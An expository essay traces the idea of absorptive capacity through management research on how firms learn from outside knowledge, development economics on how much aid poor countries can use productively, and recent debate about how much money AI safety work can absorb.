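More conversation between the two managers probably wouldn't have settled this, because each could already explain what the other wanted. They disagreed about how the company should sell and whose staff should do it. Easterby-Smith and colleagues concluded that a theory of absorptive capacity has to include power, because what an organization does with new knowledge depends partly on who gains and who loses. Their evidence for WebCo comes mainly from interviews with 18 people at one company, so it cannot show how often politics decides the outcome. But it does show that a project team, a typical social integration mechanism, can work because it gives one side of an argument control of the process.

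### Todorova and Durisin's objections

Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin had already proposed adding power to the model in 2007. Their critique accepted much of Zahra and George's revision but rearranged its steps. Kallio-Könnö recounts that they wanted to restore Cohen and Levinthal's first step, recognizing the value of new information, which Zahra and George had dropped. A firm that can't tell which outside knowledge is valuable may acquire a lot of the wrong kind.

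Zahra and George still include recognition, since their definition of acquisition covers identifying knowledge that is critical to the firm, but it is easy to lose in measurement. To measure acquisition, Jansen and colleagues asked whether staff visit other branches, meet customers to learn from them and approach outside advisers, but not whether staff can judge what they hear. They did ask about quickly recognizing the usefulness of outside knowledge, but under transformation, two steps later.

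Todorova and Durisin's other main objection was that transformation is an alternative to assimilation, not a step that follows it. People can assimilate a new idea if it fits what they already think, but if it doesn't, they have to change how they think, which is transformation. For example, a furniture maker can simply start using a slightly harder version of its usual varnish, but its staff have to rethink how a finish dries before they can properly understand a water-based one.

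If they are right, the line between potential and realized capacity is in the wrong place. Zahra and George drew it between assimilation and transformation, but these would be alternative ways of understanding something new, so both would belong on the same side. A firm could transform its thinking about varnish, for example, and still never change its production line.

The closest thing to a reply came in 2011 from Tessa Flatten, Andreas Engelen, Malte Brettel and Zahra himself. Kallio-Könnö reports their finding that transformation is a separate dimension, which measures of acquisition, assimilation and exploitation don't capture, and takes this as support for the four-step model. It supports the model only partly, because Todorova and Durisin agreed that transformation differs from assimilation but denied that one comes after the other. Showing that the two are distinct doesn't establish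 which comes first, or whether both occur. To settle that, researchers would have to follow particular ideas through firms over time, as Easterby-Smith and colleagues did at WebCo.

### A term that researchers cited without examining

While these scholars argued over the steps, most of their colleagues weren't paying close attention to the concept. Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006), in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, analyzed 289 papers on absorptive capacity from 14 journals. Summarizing the counts, Easterby-Smith and colleagues report that most of the papers cited Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 article only in passing, 64 discussed the concept fully, and just four made a significant attempt to extend it. They add that most of the papers didn't cite any of the others, and that only six averaged more than one citation a year from the rest of the group.

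Lane and colleagues called the result reification, meaning that researchers had stopped stating the assumptions behind the concept and had begun to treat it as an all-purpose solution to a growing range of problems. For example, a researcher might say that one factory adopted a new technique faster than another because it had more absorptive capacity. Unless the researcher also describes what the first factory knew or did differently, this explanation only restates the finding.

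The small number of extensions and the lack of mutual citation suggest that the research wasn't accumulating. Passing citations alone are weaker evidence, since most famous papers collect them. Lane and colleagues also complained that researchers had concentrated on R&D and neglected other kinds of knowledge, such as marketing and management techniques. Easterby-Smith and colleagues agreed about R&D but attributed the lack of progress to most studies' use of statistical methods, which are better at testing a theory than at developing one.

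Lewin, Massini and Peeters (2011), in *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*, counted more than 10,000 papers, chapters and books that cited the concept, but wrote that the routines behind it "remain a black box". They proposed dividing these routines into internal ones, which create and manage knowledge within the firm, and external ones, which find knowledge outside and bring it in. All firms might share the same general routines, but each would carry them out in its own way. For example, two firms could both have a routine for replacing outdated practices, but one might use an annual review while the other responds to the strongest complaints.

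In *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2010) mapped the literature by its citations and found a similar gap. Researchers had mostly studied the tangible results of absorptive capacity and relatively neglected individual employees and the design of organizations. It remained unclear how a firm's capacity arises from what its people do together. Cohen and Levinthal had discussed this at length in 1990, but later researchers had mostly turned to things that were easier to count.

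### What researchers measure

Nobody can observe absorptive capacity directly. The most common stand-in from company records is R&D intensity, which is useful because many firms report it. But it measures spending, whether or not anyone learns from it, and includes work unrelated to outside knowledge. It also misses other ways of learning, such as when WebCo learned a new way of selling by buying another company.

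Other researchers use patents to measure absorptive capacity. They may count a firm's patents to estimate how much it knows, or treat a patent that cites another firm's patent as a sign that knowledge has passed between them. Patents describe inventions in some detail, so they give more information about the content of a firm's knowledge than its spending does. However, many useful things cannot be patented, and firms keep others secret. Patents are also a common measure of innovation, and if a researcher uses them for both, firms with more absorptive capacity may appear to innovate more largely because the two measures overlap.

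Researchers can use questionnaires to ask about each of the four steps, including ones that company records don't show. But the answers are usually managers' opinions of their own organizations. A manager whose unit has just had a good year may remember it as quick to learn, well organized and full of new ideas, and the answers will then be correlated even if learning had nothing to do with the good year.

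These measures don't agree very well. Zou, Ertug and George (2018), in *The capacity to innovate*, found a few questionnaire studies that also recorded R&D intensity. The average correlation between the two measures was 0.185, so differences in R&D intensity accounted for only about 3% of the differences in questionnaire scores. Zou and colleagues suggested that research spending doesn't capture all four steps. The questionnaires may also partly measure something else, such as managers' confidence.

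*Conceptuación y medición del constructo capacidad de absorción*, a Spanish review, points out that most theorists describe absorptive capacity as a complex process, while those who test the theory tend to measure a single stock of knowledge. Seventeen years after Zahra and George proposed their version of the concept, Maldonado, Salaiz and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Stock of the Absorptive Capacity Construct and its Dimensions*, were still comparing versions with one, two and several dimensions.

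### Learning from whom?

A single score for each firm also ignores whom the firm is learning from. Lane and Lubatkin (1998), in *Relative Absorptive-Capacity and Interorganizational Learning*, noticed that the usual definition implies that a firm can learn equally well from every other organization. But a hospital may learn quickly from another hospital and slowly from an airline, even if the airline has more to teach it about safety. Lane and Lubatkin therefore proposed that absorptive capacity is a relative property of two organizations, the one learning and the one teaching.

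In their account, how well one firm learns from another depends on how similar the two are in knowledge, organizational structures, pay policies, and dominant logics, meaning their managers' shared assumptions about what matters in the business. Pay policies can matter because a firm that rewards its scientists for publishing will probably organize research differently from one that rewards them for meeting product deadlines, and each may find the other's methods hard to follow.

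Lane and Lubatkin tested this on research alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. Firms learned more from partners whose basic scientific knowledge and pay practices resembled their own, and the measures of the relationship explained more of the variation in learning than research spending did. This is a serious problem for studies that use only R&D intensity, because a firm with one research budget may have a dozen partners and won't learn equally from all of them.

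The general, or absolute, kind of capacity, which a firm has regardless of its partner, still matters. *Cross-border R&D Alliances, Absorptive Capacity and Technology Learning*, a study of the chemical and pharmaceutical industry, separated it from the relative kind and reported that it had a pronounced effect. Firms learned more if they were quick to adopt new technologies and had been in alliances before. The timing of the measurement also matters. Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012), in *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, tracked learning through patents that cited a partner's patents, and found that learning rose and then fell over the life of an alliance. A researcher who measures each alliance only once may catch some near their peak and others after it.

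### A test inside one bank

Jansen and colleagues tested the division between potential and realized capacity in more detail. In 2002 they sent a questionnaire to the general managers of 769 units of a large European financial services firm, and 462 replied. The average unit had about 33 full-time employees. Because all the units belonged to one firm and were in one country, differences between companies, industries and countries couldn't distort the comparison.

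No suitable questionnaire existed, so they wrote their own, in which managers rated 21 statements about the four steps from 1 to 7. The four groups of answers that the theory predicts fitted the data moderately well, and clearly better than one or two groups. The steps therefore seem to be distinct, at least to managers.

The division into two halves, potential and realized capacity, fared less well. If these groupings are real, acquisition should go together with assimilation, and transformation with exploitation. Transformation and exploitation did, with a correlation of 0.55. But acquisition had a correlation of only 0.28 with assimilation, lower than its 0.35 with transformation. Assimilation and transformation, which Zahra and George put in different halves, had a correlation of 0.50. In the answers, assimilation, transformation and exploitation seem to go together, while acquisition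 is somewhat separate. The close relationship between assimilation and transformation fits Todorova and Durisin's proposal to put those two steps side by side.

The correlation between acquisition and exploitation, the first and last steps, was 0.07, so a unit that was good at gathering knowledge was hardly more likely than any other to be good at using it. This is the study's best evidence for Zahra and George's central idea, and it suggests that organizations like the second furniture maker are common.

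Jansen and colleagues also studied which management practices help with which steps. The table gives their estimates of how strongly each practice was associated with each step, holding constant the other practices and several features of the unit. An estimate of 0.20 means that a unit one standard deviation higher on the practice scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the step. Estimates marked "ns" were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

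| Practice | Acquisition | Assimilation | Transformation | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liaison staff, task forces and teams that link departments | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 (ns) |
| Staff take part in higher-level decisions | 0.21 | 0.01 (ns) | 0.11 | -0.01 (ns) |
| Staff rotate between jobs | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 (ns) |
| Written rules and procedures | -0.03 (ns) | 0.06 (ns) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
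| Repetitive, predictable tasks | -0.20 | -0.11 | -0.14 | -0.06 (ns) |
| Dense contacts among staff | 0.07 (ns) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Newcomers learn the job together and from experienced colleagues | -0.02 (ns) | 0.07 (ns) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The first three practices, which bring different people and departments together, were associated mainly with taking in knowledge, while the last two, which build close relationships and common habits, were associated mainly with using it. A manager who wants a unit to use its knowledge better might therefore gain little from job rotation and more from how the unit trains its recruits.

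Jansen and colleagues found full support for six of their 14 hypotheses and partial support for three. Dense contacts helped units assimilate outside knowledge, though they had expected close-knit units to be worse at taking it in, as Cohen and Levinthal's discussion of the not-invented-here syndrome would suggest. They also found no sign that repetitive work helped units use new knowledge, though they had expected it to.

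The questionnaire's wording may explain some of the strongest results. One of its statements about exploitation is "Our unit has a clear division of roles and responsibilities", and managers of units with many written rules would be expected to tend to agree. Another is that employees have a common language for the unit's products, which is one aim of shared training. A different problem is that three of the six acquisition questions are about contact with headquarters, other branches or other divisions, so they partly measure how well a unit learns from the rest of its own firm.

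Jansen and colleagues did have one outcome that didn't depend on managers' opinions. The firm had recently launched a new employee benefits service, and it kept records of how many of these services clients had bought. All four steps had weak positive correlations with this number, from 0.13 for assimilation to 0.23 for acquisition.

Jansen and colleagues also compared the units' financial results. In fast-changing markets, units that were good at acquisition and assimilation tended to do better, while units that were good at exploitation tended to do worse. They called these findings preliminary. If the findings hold up, a high efficiency factor isn't always desirable, because a unit that applies everything it learns may put its effort into products that soon go out of date. Better evidence would require studying more than one firm and following units over time, since a single survey can't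 show whether a practice improved learning or good learners adopted the practice.

### What hundreds of studies add up to

Zou and colleagues, including the George of Zahra and George, combined the results of 241 studies of absorptive capacity in a meta-analysis, which estimates an average effect across studies. They separated the studies that used archival measures, such as R&D intensity, from those that used questionnaires. The table gives the average correlations between absorptive capacity and various outcomes, adjusted for unreliable measurement.

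| Outcome | Archival measures | Questionnaires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation in general | 0.135 | 0.476 |
| New or improved products | 0.172 | 0.529 |
| Receiving knowledge from other firms | not reported | 0.394 |
| Financial performance, from accounts | -0.005 | 0.171 |
| Financial performance, in managers' opinion | not reported | 0.364 |

Firms with more absorptive capacity do innovate more, whichever way researchers measure it, but the strength of the relationship depends heavily on the method. Studies using questionnaires link absorptive capacity to about 23% of the variation in innovation, while studies using archival measures link it to about 2%. Among archival studies, the average correlation was 0.200 in those that looked at firms at a single point in time and 0.041 in those that followed them over several periods.

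The true relationship may lie somewhere between the two columns. Research spending is a crude measure, and crude measures usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. Questionnaires probably make it look stronger, because the same manager often rates both the learning and the results. The last two rows hint at this, since the correlation was about twice as high when the financial results came from managers' opinions as when they came from accounts.

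Zou and colleagues also examined how absorptive capacity might lead to better financial results. They fitted a model in which it can affect those results directly or through innovation and knowledge from other firms. Adding these indirect routes reduced the estimated direct effect from 0.127 to 0.005, which is almost zero. This agrees with Zahra and George, and with Cohen and Levinthal's remark that the benefits are indirect. However, Zou and colleagues had too few studies to estimate two of the model's correlations, so they took them from an earlier meta-analysis. A model built from correlations also cannot rule out that profitable firms have more money to spend on learning and innovation.

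Song, Gnyawali and colleagues reached a more complicated answer the same year in *In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* (2018). They divided absorptive capacity into effort (what a firm invests in building knowledge), knowledge base (what it currently knows) and process (how knowledge spreads inside it). The knowledge base affected performance only through knowledge acquisition and innovation, while effort and process also affected it in other ways.

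Song and colleagues found that researchers used the effort dimension most often, and that it had the weakest average effect. Studies that rely on research spending, as Cohen and Levinthal's did, may therefore understate how much absorptive capacity matters. The finding also supports Zahra and George's decision to look at processes, although Song and colleagues' process dimension covers only how knowledge spreads inside the firm, not all four steps.

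Zou and colleagues also tested the claim about social integration. Across 22 questionnaire studies, they compared how integrated the firms were (whether they had a common identity, trust and little divisive conflict) with how strongly absorptive capacity correlated with innovation. The correlation was about 0.09 higher where the average integration score was higher by a tenth of the scale. This fits Zahra and George's prediction, but the comparison is between studies that differ in many other ways, and it doesn't directly measure whether integrated firms turn more of their potential capacity into realized capacity.

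Older firms had slightly less absorptive capacity than younger ones, with a correlation of -0.040, which doesn't fit well with the view that it builds up over time. Among firms of all sizes, there was no overall relationship between absorptive capacity and size. Zou and colleagues attributed the age result to organizational inertia, the tendency of old firms to resist change. The correlation is too small to be much help in predicting which firms learn well. It also doesn't contradict Cohen and Levinthal, who said that *related* knowledge matters, because much of what an old firm knows may be unrelated to the latest discoveries.

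In *Absorptive capacity in a more (or less) absorptive environment*, Stettler, Moosauer and colleagues (2024) combined 145 studies covering 434,985 firms. They confirmed that firms with more absorptive capacity tend to innovate more, and found that this relationship was almost twice as strong in the smartphone era as before the internet or in its early years. They attribute the increase to better communication technology and the wider sharing of information. The relationship was also about twice as strong in low-tech manufacturing and services as in high-tech industries, possibly because ordinary firms may have more to gain from ideas that are already common elsewhere.

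Absorptive capacity was also more closely associated with bringing products to market than with inventing them. Zou and colleagues had similarly found a weaker correlation with innovation when the innovations were radical. Both results suggest that firms use outside knowledge mostly to improve on what exists. An organization hoping for a breakthrough may get less help from absorptive capacity than the theory's reputation implies.

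Zahra and George expected strong legal protection to make realized capacity more valuable. Stettler and colleagues found that the link between absorptive capacity and innovation was weaker in North America and Europe, where protection is strong, than in places with less of it. Both can be true, because strong patents may make it harder for a firm to build on other people's ideas but easier to profit from the few it manages to use. Stettler and colleagues measured innovation, not lasting profits, and the regions they compared differ in much more than their patent laws.

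## Where does the idea of absorbing money come from?

Economists were writing about how much money a country could absorb more than thirty years before Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 paper. They came to the question through a calculation. In the 1950s, as Boianovsky (2015) recounts in *Beyond capital fundamentalism*, planners adapted a formula from the growth theories of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar to work out how much capital a poor country needed:

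growth rate = share of output invested ÷ capital needed to produce one more unit of output a year

Suppose a country needs $3 of new capital to produce another $1 a year. To grow by 5% a year, it must invest 15% of its output. If its people save only 9%, foreigners have to supply the other 6%.

The formula assumes that somebody can build and run whatever the money pays for. Harrod and Domar hadn't meant it for this purpose, and by 1966 Domar was calling development "essentially not a capital but a human problem." Economists who shared this worry wanted to know how much capital a country could use, as well as how much it needed.

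### The first estimates

In 1957, Max Millikan and Walt Rostow proposed that rich countries supply as much capital as poor countries could absorb, meaning as much as those countries could be expected to use productively. Under this proposal, the estimate of absorptive capacity would determine the size of the aid budget.

Planners had a similar problem with their own country's savings. In *The optimum rate of investment*, Branko Horvat (1958) asked how much a country should invest. He had worked at Yugoslavia's Federal Planning Institute before studying in Manchester, according to Stipetić (2003), in *Branko Horvat and Economic Science*. In *A Model of Maximal Economic Growth* (1972), Horvat argued that faster growth at first makes investment more productive, but that every economy has a limited absorptive capacity, so returns eventually diminish. If investment keeps rising, a further dollar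 eventually adds nothing to output.

Rosenstein-Rodan (1961), in *International Aid for Underdeveloped Countries*, set a stricter test, which required total investment to cover its costs and also yield a reasonable increase in income. He thought many poor countries could raise their investment by 20 to 30% within a few years, but not much faster, because their own people had to do most of the organizing and administration, and foreign experts could only supplement them.

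Rosenstein-Rodan suggested estimating a country's capacity by looking at how much its investment had grown over the past five years or more, and at whether people saved a larger share of any added income than of their income as a whole. He would then add a judgment of how well the country was organized. He argued that this was less arbitrary than it sounded, because businessmen, economists and "even average tourists" broadly agreed on which countries had potential.

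He also distinguished the capacity to absorb capital from the capacity to repay it. If a country can use $100 million productively but repay only $60 million, it should still get the full amount, with the rest as grants or very cheap loans.

Past investment is a flawed guide to how much money a country can absorb. Investment may have grown only because more aid arrived, and some of it may have been wasted. Adler made this objection to a similar measure by the economist Hollis Chenery. A donor who relied on such a measure could give a country too much money one year and take the resulting construction as proof that the country could absorb more the next.

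### Adler's schedule

By 1964, policymakers were starting to disagree about absorptive capacity. Some thought poor countries could use far more money than they were getting, and wanted larger aid programs. Others saw a shortage of good projects and concluded that these countries already had more money than they could absorb. The Brookings Institution brought together economists from the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and the US Agency for International Development. They decided that someone should first define the term, and Adler volunteered. According to the foreword to his paper, economists had used the concept "rather uncritically in the past."

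Adler treated absorptive capacity as a schedule, a list or curve showing the expected return at each level of investment. This was essentially John Maynard Keynes's marginal efficiency of capital. To get a single figure from the schedule, someone has to choose a cut-off rate of return.

Adler thought that the schedule started high in poor countries and then fell steeply. The first projects might earn a great deal because capital was scarce. Simon Kuznets had guessed that existing capital earned at least twice as much in poor countries as in rich ones. But good projects soon ran out because poor countries lacked co-operant factors, such as skilled workers and managers. Rich countries had more of these, so returns fell gently and the limit hardly mattered in practice.

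The table gives an invented schedule for a small country.

| Project | Cost | Expected yearly return | Total cost so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Port repairs | $20 million | 16% | $20 million |
| Main road | $30 million | 12% | $50 million |
| Cement works | $25 million | 9% | $75 million |
| Railway line | $40 million | 5% | $115 million |
| Second airport | $15 million | 2% | $130 million |

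If the lowest acceptable return is 8%, the country can absorb $75 million. If donors lower it to 4%, the country can absorb $115 million, even though its engineers, managers and projects haven't changed. The extra $40 million will bring in only $2 million a year.

Alternatively, donors could keep the 8% rule and help the country train railway staff. If the railway then carries enough freight to earn 9%, capacity also rises to $115 million, but the line now brings in $3.6 million a year, minus the cost of the training. Someone who heard only that the country's absorptive capacity had grown by $40 million couldn't tell which had happened.

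Donors did lower the acceptable return in practice. In a 1964 manual, the US Agency for International Development told staff to apply an interest rate of 3.5% to the foreign part of a project's cost and local rates to the domestic part, or 6% if local rates were unclear. Adler saw little economic sense in accepting lower returns. He thought it was justified only if the project would produce the missing skills or other factors and the country couldn't get them another way, such as by importing them. He didn't object to a project that earned little at first while its workers learned, as long as it earned an acceptable return over its whole life.

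Officials also stretched capacity by arguing that a project with a low return had external economies, meaning benefits to people outside the project. Adler accepted that such benefits exist and wanted to count them wherever someone could identify the recipients. But he thought people abused the argument, and quoted the economist Edward Mason's remark that "an external economy is the last refuge of a scoundrel." Low returns also leave less money to reinvest, so a country that accepts them may be able to absorb more capital but have less of its own to invest.

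### More time, and projects that need each other

Any figure for absorptive capacity also depends on how much time there is to spend the money. In the short run, Adler argued, a country can absorb only as much as it can use with its idle co-operant factors. Over three or four years, it can bring in or train some of the people it lacks. In the long run, its capacity depends on how the whole economy develops.

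In practice, Adler suggested judging capacity by how far the available projects had progressed. Short-run capacity consists of projects that engineers have fully designed and economists have found viable. Medium-run capacity consists of projects that look worthwhile but don't yet have blueprints. A country with $50 million of finished designs and $200 million of promising ideas would therefore have a short-run capacity of $50 million and a medium-run capacity of $200 million. A country's capacity can also fall, for example if its administration deteriorates. Adler suspected that this had happened in some parts of Africa that France had controlled.

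Some projects are worth much more together than apart. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and would earn $4 million a year after running costs by selling electricity to existing customers, a return of 4%. An aluminum smelter costs another $60 million and is only worth building if it has cheap power. Together they would earn $16 million a year, or 10%. A donor who requires 8% would reject the dam alone but should pay for the pair. Adler gave the Volta project in Ghana as a real example of a dam that needed a large customer from the start.

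In such cases, returns rise as investment increases, at least for a while. Rosenstein-Rodan (1957), in *Notes on the Theory of the "Big Push"*, had gone further, arguing that a whole development program needs a minimum level of resources to have any chance of success. Adler accepted the point for small groups of projects, but he doubted that many poor countries could manage a truly big push, because they couldn't increase their supply of skilled people and other co-operant factors quickly enough.

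Combining projects also makes it easier to overstate returns, whether deliberately or by mistake. A planner could add the profits of every car factory to the return on a steel mill. Adler would count only the mill's own return, since the steel's market price already reflects what buyers will pay for it. He also described proposals to modernize railways by buying new equipment, closing unprofitable branch lines and dismissing surplus staff. If the railway could have closed the lines without buying anything, the savings weren't a return on the new equipment, and counting them would overstate how much capital the railway could absorb.

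Even with careful accounting, all of these returns are forecasts. Adler thought uncertainty about them was probably the main reason people disagreed so widely about absorptive capacity. A project's supporters tend to play down the risks, while lenders who don't know the country may be too cautious. Two experts who agree about the country's engineers may still give different figures because they disagree about next decade's traffic.

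### Five kinds of limit

Adler grouped the limits on absorptive capacity under five headings. The table summarizes them, along with his view of how much foreign advisers, managers and trainers could help.

| What is lacking | Example | Can outside help supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Nobody has records of a river's flow, so engineers cannot plan a power station | Yes, but collecting data and adapting technology take time |
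| Skills | Too few people can prepare projects, build them or operate them | Yes, through foreign firms and training |
| Management experience | A civil servant with good technical training runs a state factory badly | Partly, but small firms cannot afford foreign managers |
| Effective institutions | Investors wait so long for permits that promising projects stop being worthwhile | Only slowly, and not one project at a time |
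| Favorable cultural and social conditions | Workers don't want fixed hours and close supervision | No, only development itself would change this |

Lenders had worried for years about the shortage of people who could prepare and appraise projects. Rich countries were short of them too, so donors couldn't simply send more experts. Adler treated management separately because he doubted that anyone could teach it systematically. Edith Penrose had given managers a similar role in her 1959 theory of how fast firms can grow.

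The last heading is the weakest, because Adler offered hardly any evidence for it and an adviser can always blame a failed project on the local culture. For example, a worker who refuses a factory job may dislike supervision, or may earn more by farming.

Limits also differ from one part of an economy to another. A highway department may have too few engineers and too little information about traffic to use more money, while the irrigation department could use twice its budget. A single figure for the country would hide these differences. Adler also pointed out that the capacity for oil investment in an uninhabited part of the Sahara might be unlimited if the oil companies could bring in everything they needed, including the workers.

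Adler therefore concluded that general prescriptions for raising absorptive capacity were unlikely to mean much. It was more useful to find out what a particular project lacked and supply it if possible. For example, training more economists won't help a dam that lacks a customer for its electricity.

### A limit that rises with practice

Chenery and Alan Strout soon gave absorptive capacity a place in a formal model of aid. Fei and Ranis (1967), in *Foreign Assistance and Economic Development Revisited*, set out its structure. In the model, a typical poor country begins in a phase when it lacks the managers, skilled workers and civil servants to carry out more investment. Its investment can then grow only at a fixed rate, B, which stands for its absorptive capacity:

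investment after t years = investment now × (1 + B)ᵗ

aid needed = investment − domestic savings

(The original uses continuous growth, but the idea is the same.) If B is 10%, a country that invests $100 million now can invest about $161 million in five years. If it saves $80 million this year, it needs $20 million of aid. If a donor offers $50 million, the country won't have the people to invest the other $30 million.

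Later in the model, the country has enough skills but too little saving, and later still it runs short of foreign currency to pay for imports. Absorptive capacity is the main limit only in the first phase, so a country that isn't growing may lack money rather than the capacity to use it.

Chenery and Strout expressed absorptive capacity as a speed, whereas Adler had expressed it as an amount at a chosen return. In their model, the speed depends on how quickly people learn to invest by doing it. Fei and Ranis objected that this idea would be more convincing if a theory of learning supported it. They also thought it unrealistic to keep B and the model's other rates fixed while a country's whole economy changed.

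Cohen and Levinthal later offered a theory of learning, but theirs was about how firms absorb knowledge. They may have borrowed the name from development economics, or the resemblance may be a coincidence. Their explanation of where absorptive capacity comes from shows little sign of drawing on that field. It relies on studies of industry, including some showing that production experience helps a firm recognize better manufacturing methods.

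The older sense remained in use after their paper appeared. In 1993, a Philippine research institute published *Absorptive Capacity for Foreign Aid*, a book about whether aid money turns into working projects.

### How much aid is too much?

In 2003, the US government was planning the Millennium Challenge Account, which would give up to $5 billion a year to perhaps 20 to 25 poor countries with relatively good policies. Clemens and Radelet (2003), in a chapter also titled *Absorptive Capacity*, asked whether those countries could use that much money. If 20 likely candidates shared it in proportion to the aid they already got, total aid would rise from 35% to 52% of national income in Nicaragua, but only from 0.4% to 0.6% in India.

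Clemens and Radelet defined absorptive capacity much as Adler had, but allowed donors to measure the return in economic growth, literacy or infant deaths prevented. They used the term "saturation point" for the level of aid at which the return falls to zero, which corresponds to the limit Horvat had described for investment. No sensible donor would give that much, because the money would do more good in another country.

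They collected eight studies that had found a positive but diminishing effect of aid on growth. One of these, by Michael Hadjimichael and colleagues, covered 31 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1986 to 1992. If A is aid as a percentage of a country's output (GDP), the study's estimate is:

effect on yearly growth, in percentage points = 0.098A − 0.002A²

The slope of this curve, 0.098 − 0.004A, is the effect of a little more aid. When aid is 5% of GDP, another 1% of GDP in aid adds about 0.08 percentage points to growth. The slope reaches zero when A is 0.098 ÷ 0.004, or 24.5% of GDP, which is the saturation point. A donor who wants each additional 1% of GDP in aid to add at least 0.04 points would stop at 14.5%. By the same equation, raising aid from 14.5% to 24.5% of GDP would add only 0.2 points to growth.

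Most of the studies implied saturation points between 15% and 45% of GDP. Clemens and Radelet warned that these were rough indications and couldn't guide policy for any particular country. The studies covered different countries and controlled for different variables, and none was designed to estimate a saturation point.

Researchers also disagreed about what changes the limit. Paul Collier and David Dollar's results implied that better policies raise it, from about 19% of GDP in a country that scores 2 on the World Bank's six-point scale to about 43% in a country that scores 4.5. Henrik Hansen and Finn Tarp, who used a different policy measure and sample, found no statistically significant evidence that aid works better where policies are better. Other researchers found no relationship between aid and growth, which left no saturation point to estimate.

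The squared term in an equation like the one above also forces the curve to turn downward somewhere if returns diminish at all, even if the real effect of aid only levels off. Estimates by Ramesh Durbarry, Norman Gemmell and David Greenaway implied saturation points of about 41 to 45% of GDP, but their data left out cases where aid exceeded 40%. Donors may also give the most aid to countries in the deepest trouble, which would make large amounts look less effective than they are.

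Mozambique shows why a donor shouldn't treat any of these figures as a ceiling. It received aid worth nearly 60% of GDP in the early 1990s, just after its civil war, and its economy then did well. Peace might have brought some of that growth without the aid, but the aid didn't prevent it.

Together, the studies are decent evidence that aid has diminishing returns where it works at all, but they don't reliably show where any country's limit lies. *The Millennium Challenge Account* (2003), the working paper the chapter drew on, concluded that the new money was unlikely to overwhelm most candidate countries if donors delivered it effectively. In a simulation based on Collier and Dollar's estimates, Clemens and Radelet found that 30 or even 40 of the poorest countries could share the $5 billion without a large drop in its average effect.

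### What goes wrong when aid arrives quickly

Clemens and Radelet wrote that when aid workers talk about absorptive capacity, they usually mean bottlenecks. A program to deliver medicines may run short of warehouses, roads or nurses. Aid can cause a bottleneck by increasing the demand for nurses, or relieve one by paying to train them. These shortages can take anywhere from months to many years to fix.

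Aid can also weaken a government, for example if donors hire away its best staff or officials come to answer to donors more than to voters. The same money may strengthen a government that is already fighting corruption and has a sound plan.

A third problem affects the whole economy. If a government spends aid on local goods and workers, it can push up their prices and make the country's exports less competitive. Spending aid on imported medicines has much less of this effect.

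Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) later distinguished between spending aid and absorbing it. In their usage, a country *spends* aid to the extent that its government runs a larger deficit than before, not counting the aid. It *absorbs* aid to the extent that it buys more from abroad than it sells, again not counting the aid. Suppose a government receives $100 million in aid and spends the equivalent of $80 million in local currency on teachers' salaries. The central bank sells $30 million of the aid dollars to importers and keeps the rest in reserve. The country has spent 80% of the aid but absorbed only 30%. Spending has risen by much more than the supply of imported goods, so prices may rise.

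Neither percentage measures whether anyone learned anything from the teachers. A country that used $100 million of aid to import useless machinery would have absorbed all of it in the IMF's sense, but little or none in Adler's.

Donors cause many of the problems they blame on absorptive capacity. Clemens and Radelet reported that some poor countries received more than a thousand visiting aid missions a year, each of which took up senior officials' time. Donors also had their own procedures and reporting rules, and often restricted their money to particular uses even when other uses would have earned more. If a project starts late because an official is waiting for a donor's approval, the delay can look like the recipient's failure.

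Hewko (2010), in *Millennium Challenge Corporation*, found that the agency running the Millennium Challenge program had at first underestimated how much capacity recipient countries lacked, and recommended much earlier training for their officials in program design, procurement and financial management. Hewko also found the agency's own approval and reporting rules too onerous, though the evidence was anecdotal and included steady complaints from recipient countries, which have an obvious interest in fewer rules. Hewko wanted the agency to drop many of its required approvals and to ask for reports once a year instead of every quarter. Unlike training, this would have freed some of the officials' time almost immediately.

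## What do AI safety funders mean by absorbing money?

Effective altruists have an older term, "room for more funding", for how much more money a charity can use. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones, made it one of its standard questions. An excellent charity may have no room for more funding if other donors have already paid for everything it does well.

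A funder with a lower funding bar will find more room in the same charity. Stating the bar makes an estimate of that room testable, but people often quote the dollar figure alone.

### Money, people or vetting

Around 2019, many effective altruists wondered why their largest donors had money to spare while capable people couldn't get grants or jobs. One explanation was that too few people could vet projects. If so, more donations wouldn't help much, and more applicants would only lengthen the queue.

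By 2021, people on LessWrong were asking the same question about AI safety. They suspected shortages of training, vetting and research groups that could employ newcomers, and suggested that funders pay for textbooks and long internships. Some objected that a lot of money would distort the research, because nobody knew how to recognize good work on such a poorly understood problem, so grants would go to whoever looked good to grantmakers. Others replied that a scarcity of money has the same effect, because rejected applicants learn to imitate what funders like. Some university researchers said they had no research engineers and too few computer chips, both of which money can buy.

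The usual words in these arguments were "constrained" and "bottleneck". They became less relevant in 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended its founder's philanthropy. In *What if the third wave is a puddle?*, Fairless (2026) recalls the earlier talk of "funding overhangs" and "megaprojects" and notes that very little came of it. Transformer reports that some nonprofits had counted on grants that FTX's Future Fund had promised, and that others later had to return money.

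### Giving before the money arrives

The question came up again when Anthropic's employees began to look rich. In December 2025, Kaufman (2025) argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that donors who share those employees' outlook should give sooner. Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity program, expected billions in new donations and thought the best projects might then be limited more by capacity than by money, because programs take time to grow.

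Kaufman imagined a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or save half for next year. That half would raise this year's funding by about 9%, but next year's by only 1%. Kaufman didn't say how quickly returns diminish. If every 1% increase in funding does the same amount of good, the money would do almost nine times as much good this year.

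This example depends only on diminishing returns, and would hold even if the charity never got better at spending money. Kaufman also favored giving soon for another reason: early donations can help a charity prepare to use later ones. Adler had made a similar point about paying to train workers before building a project that needs them.

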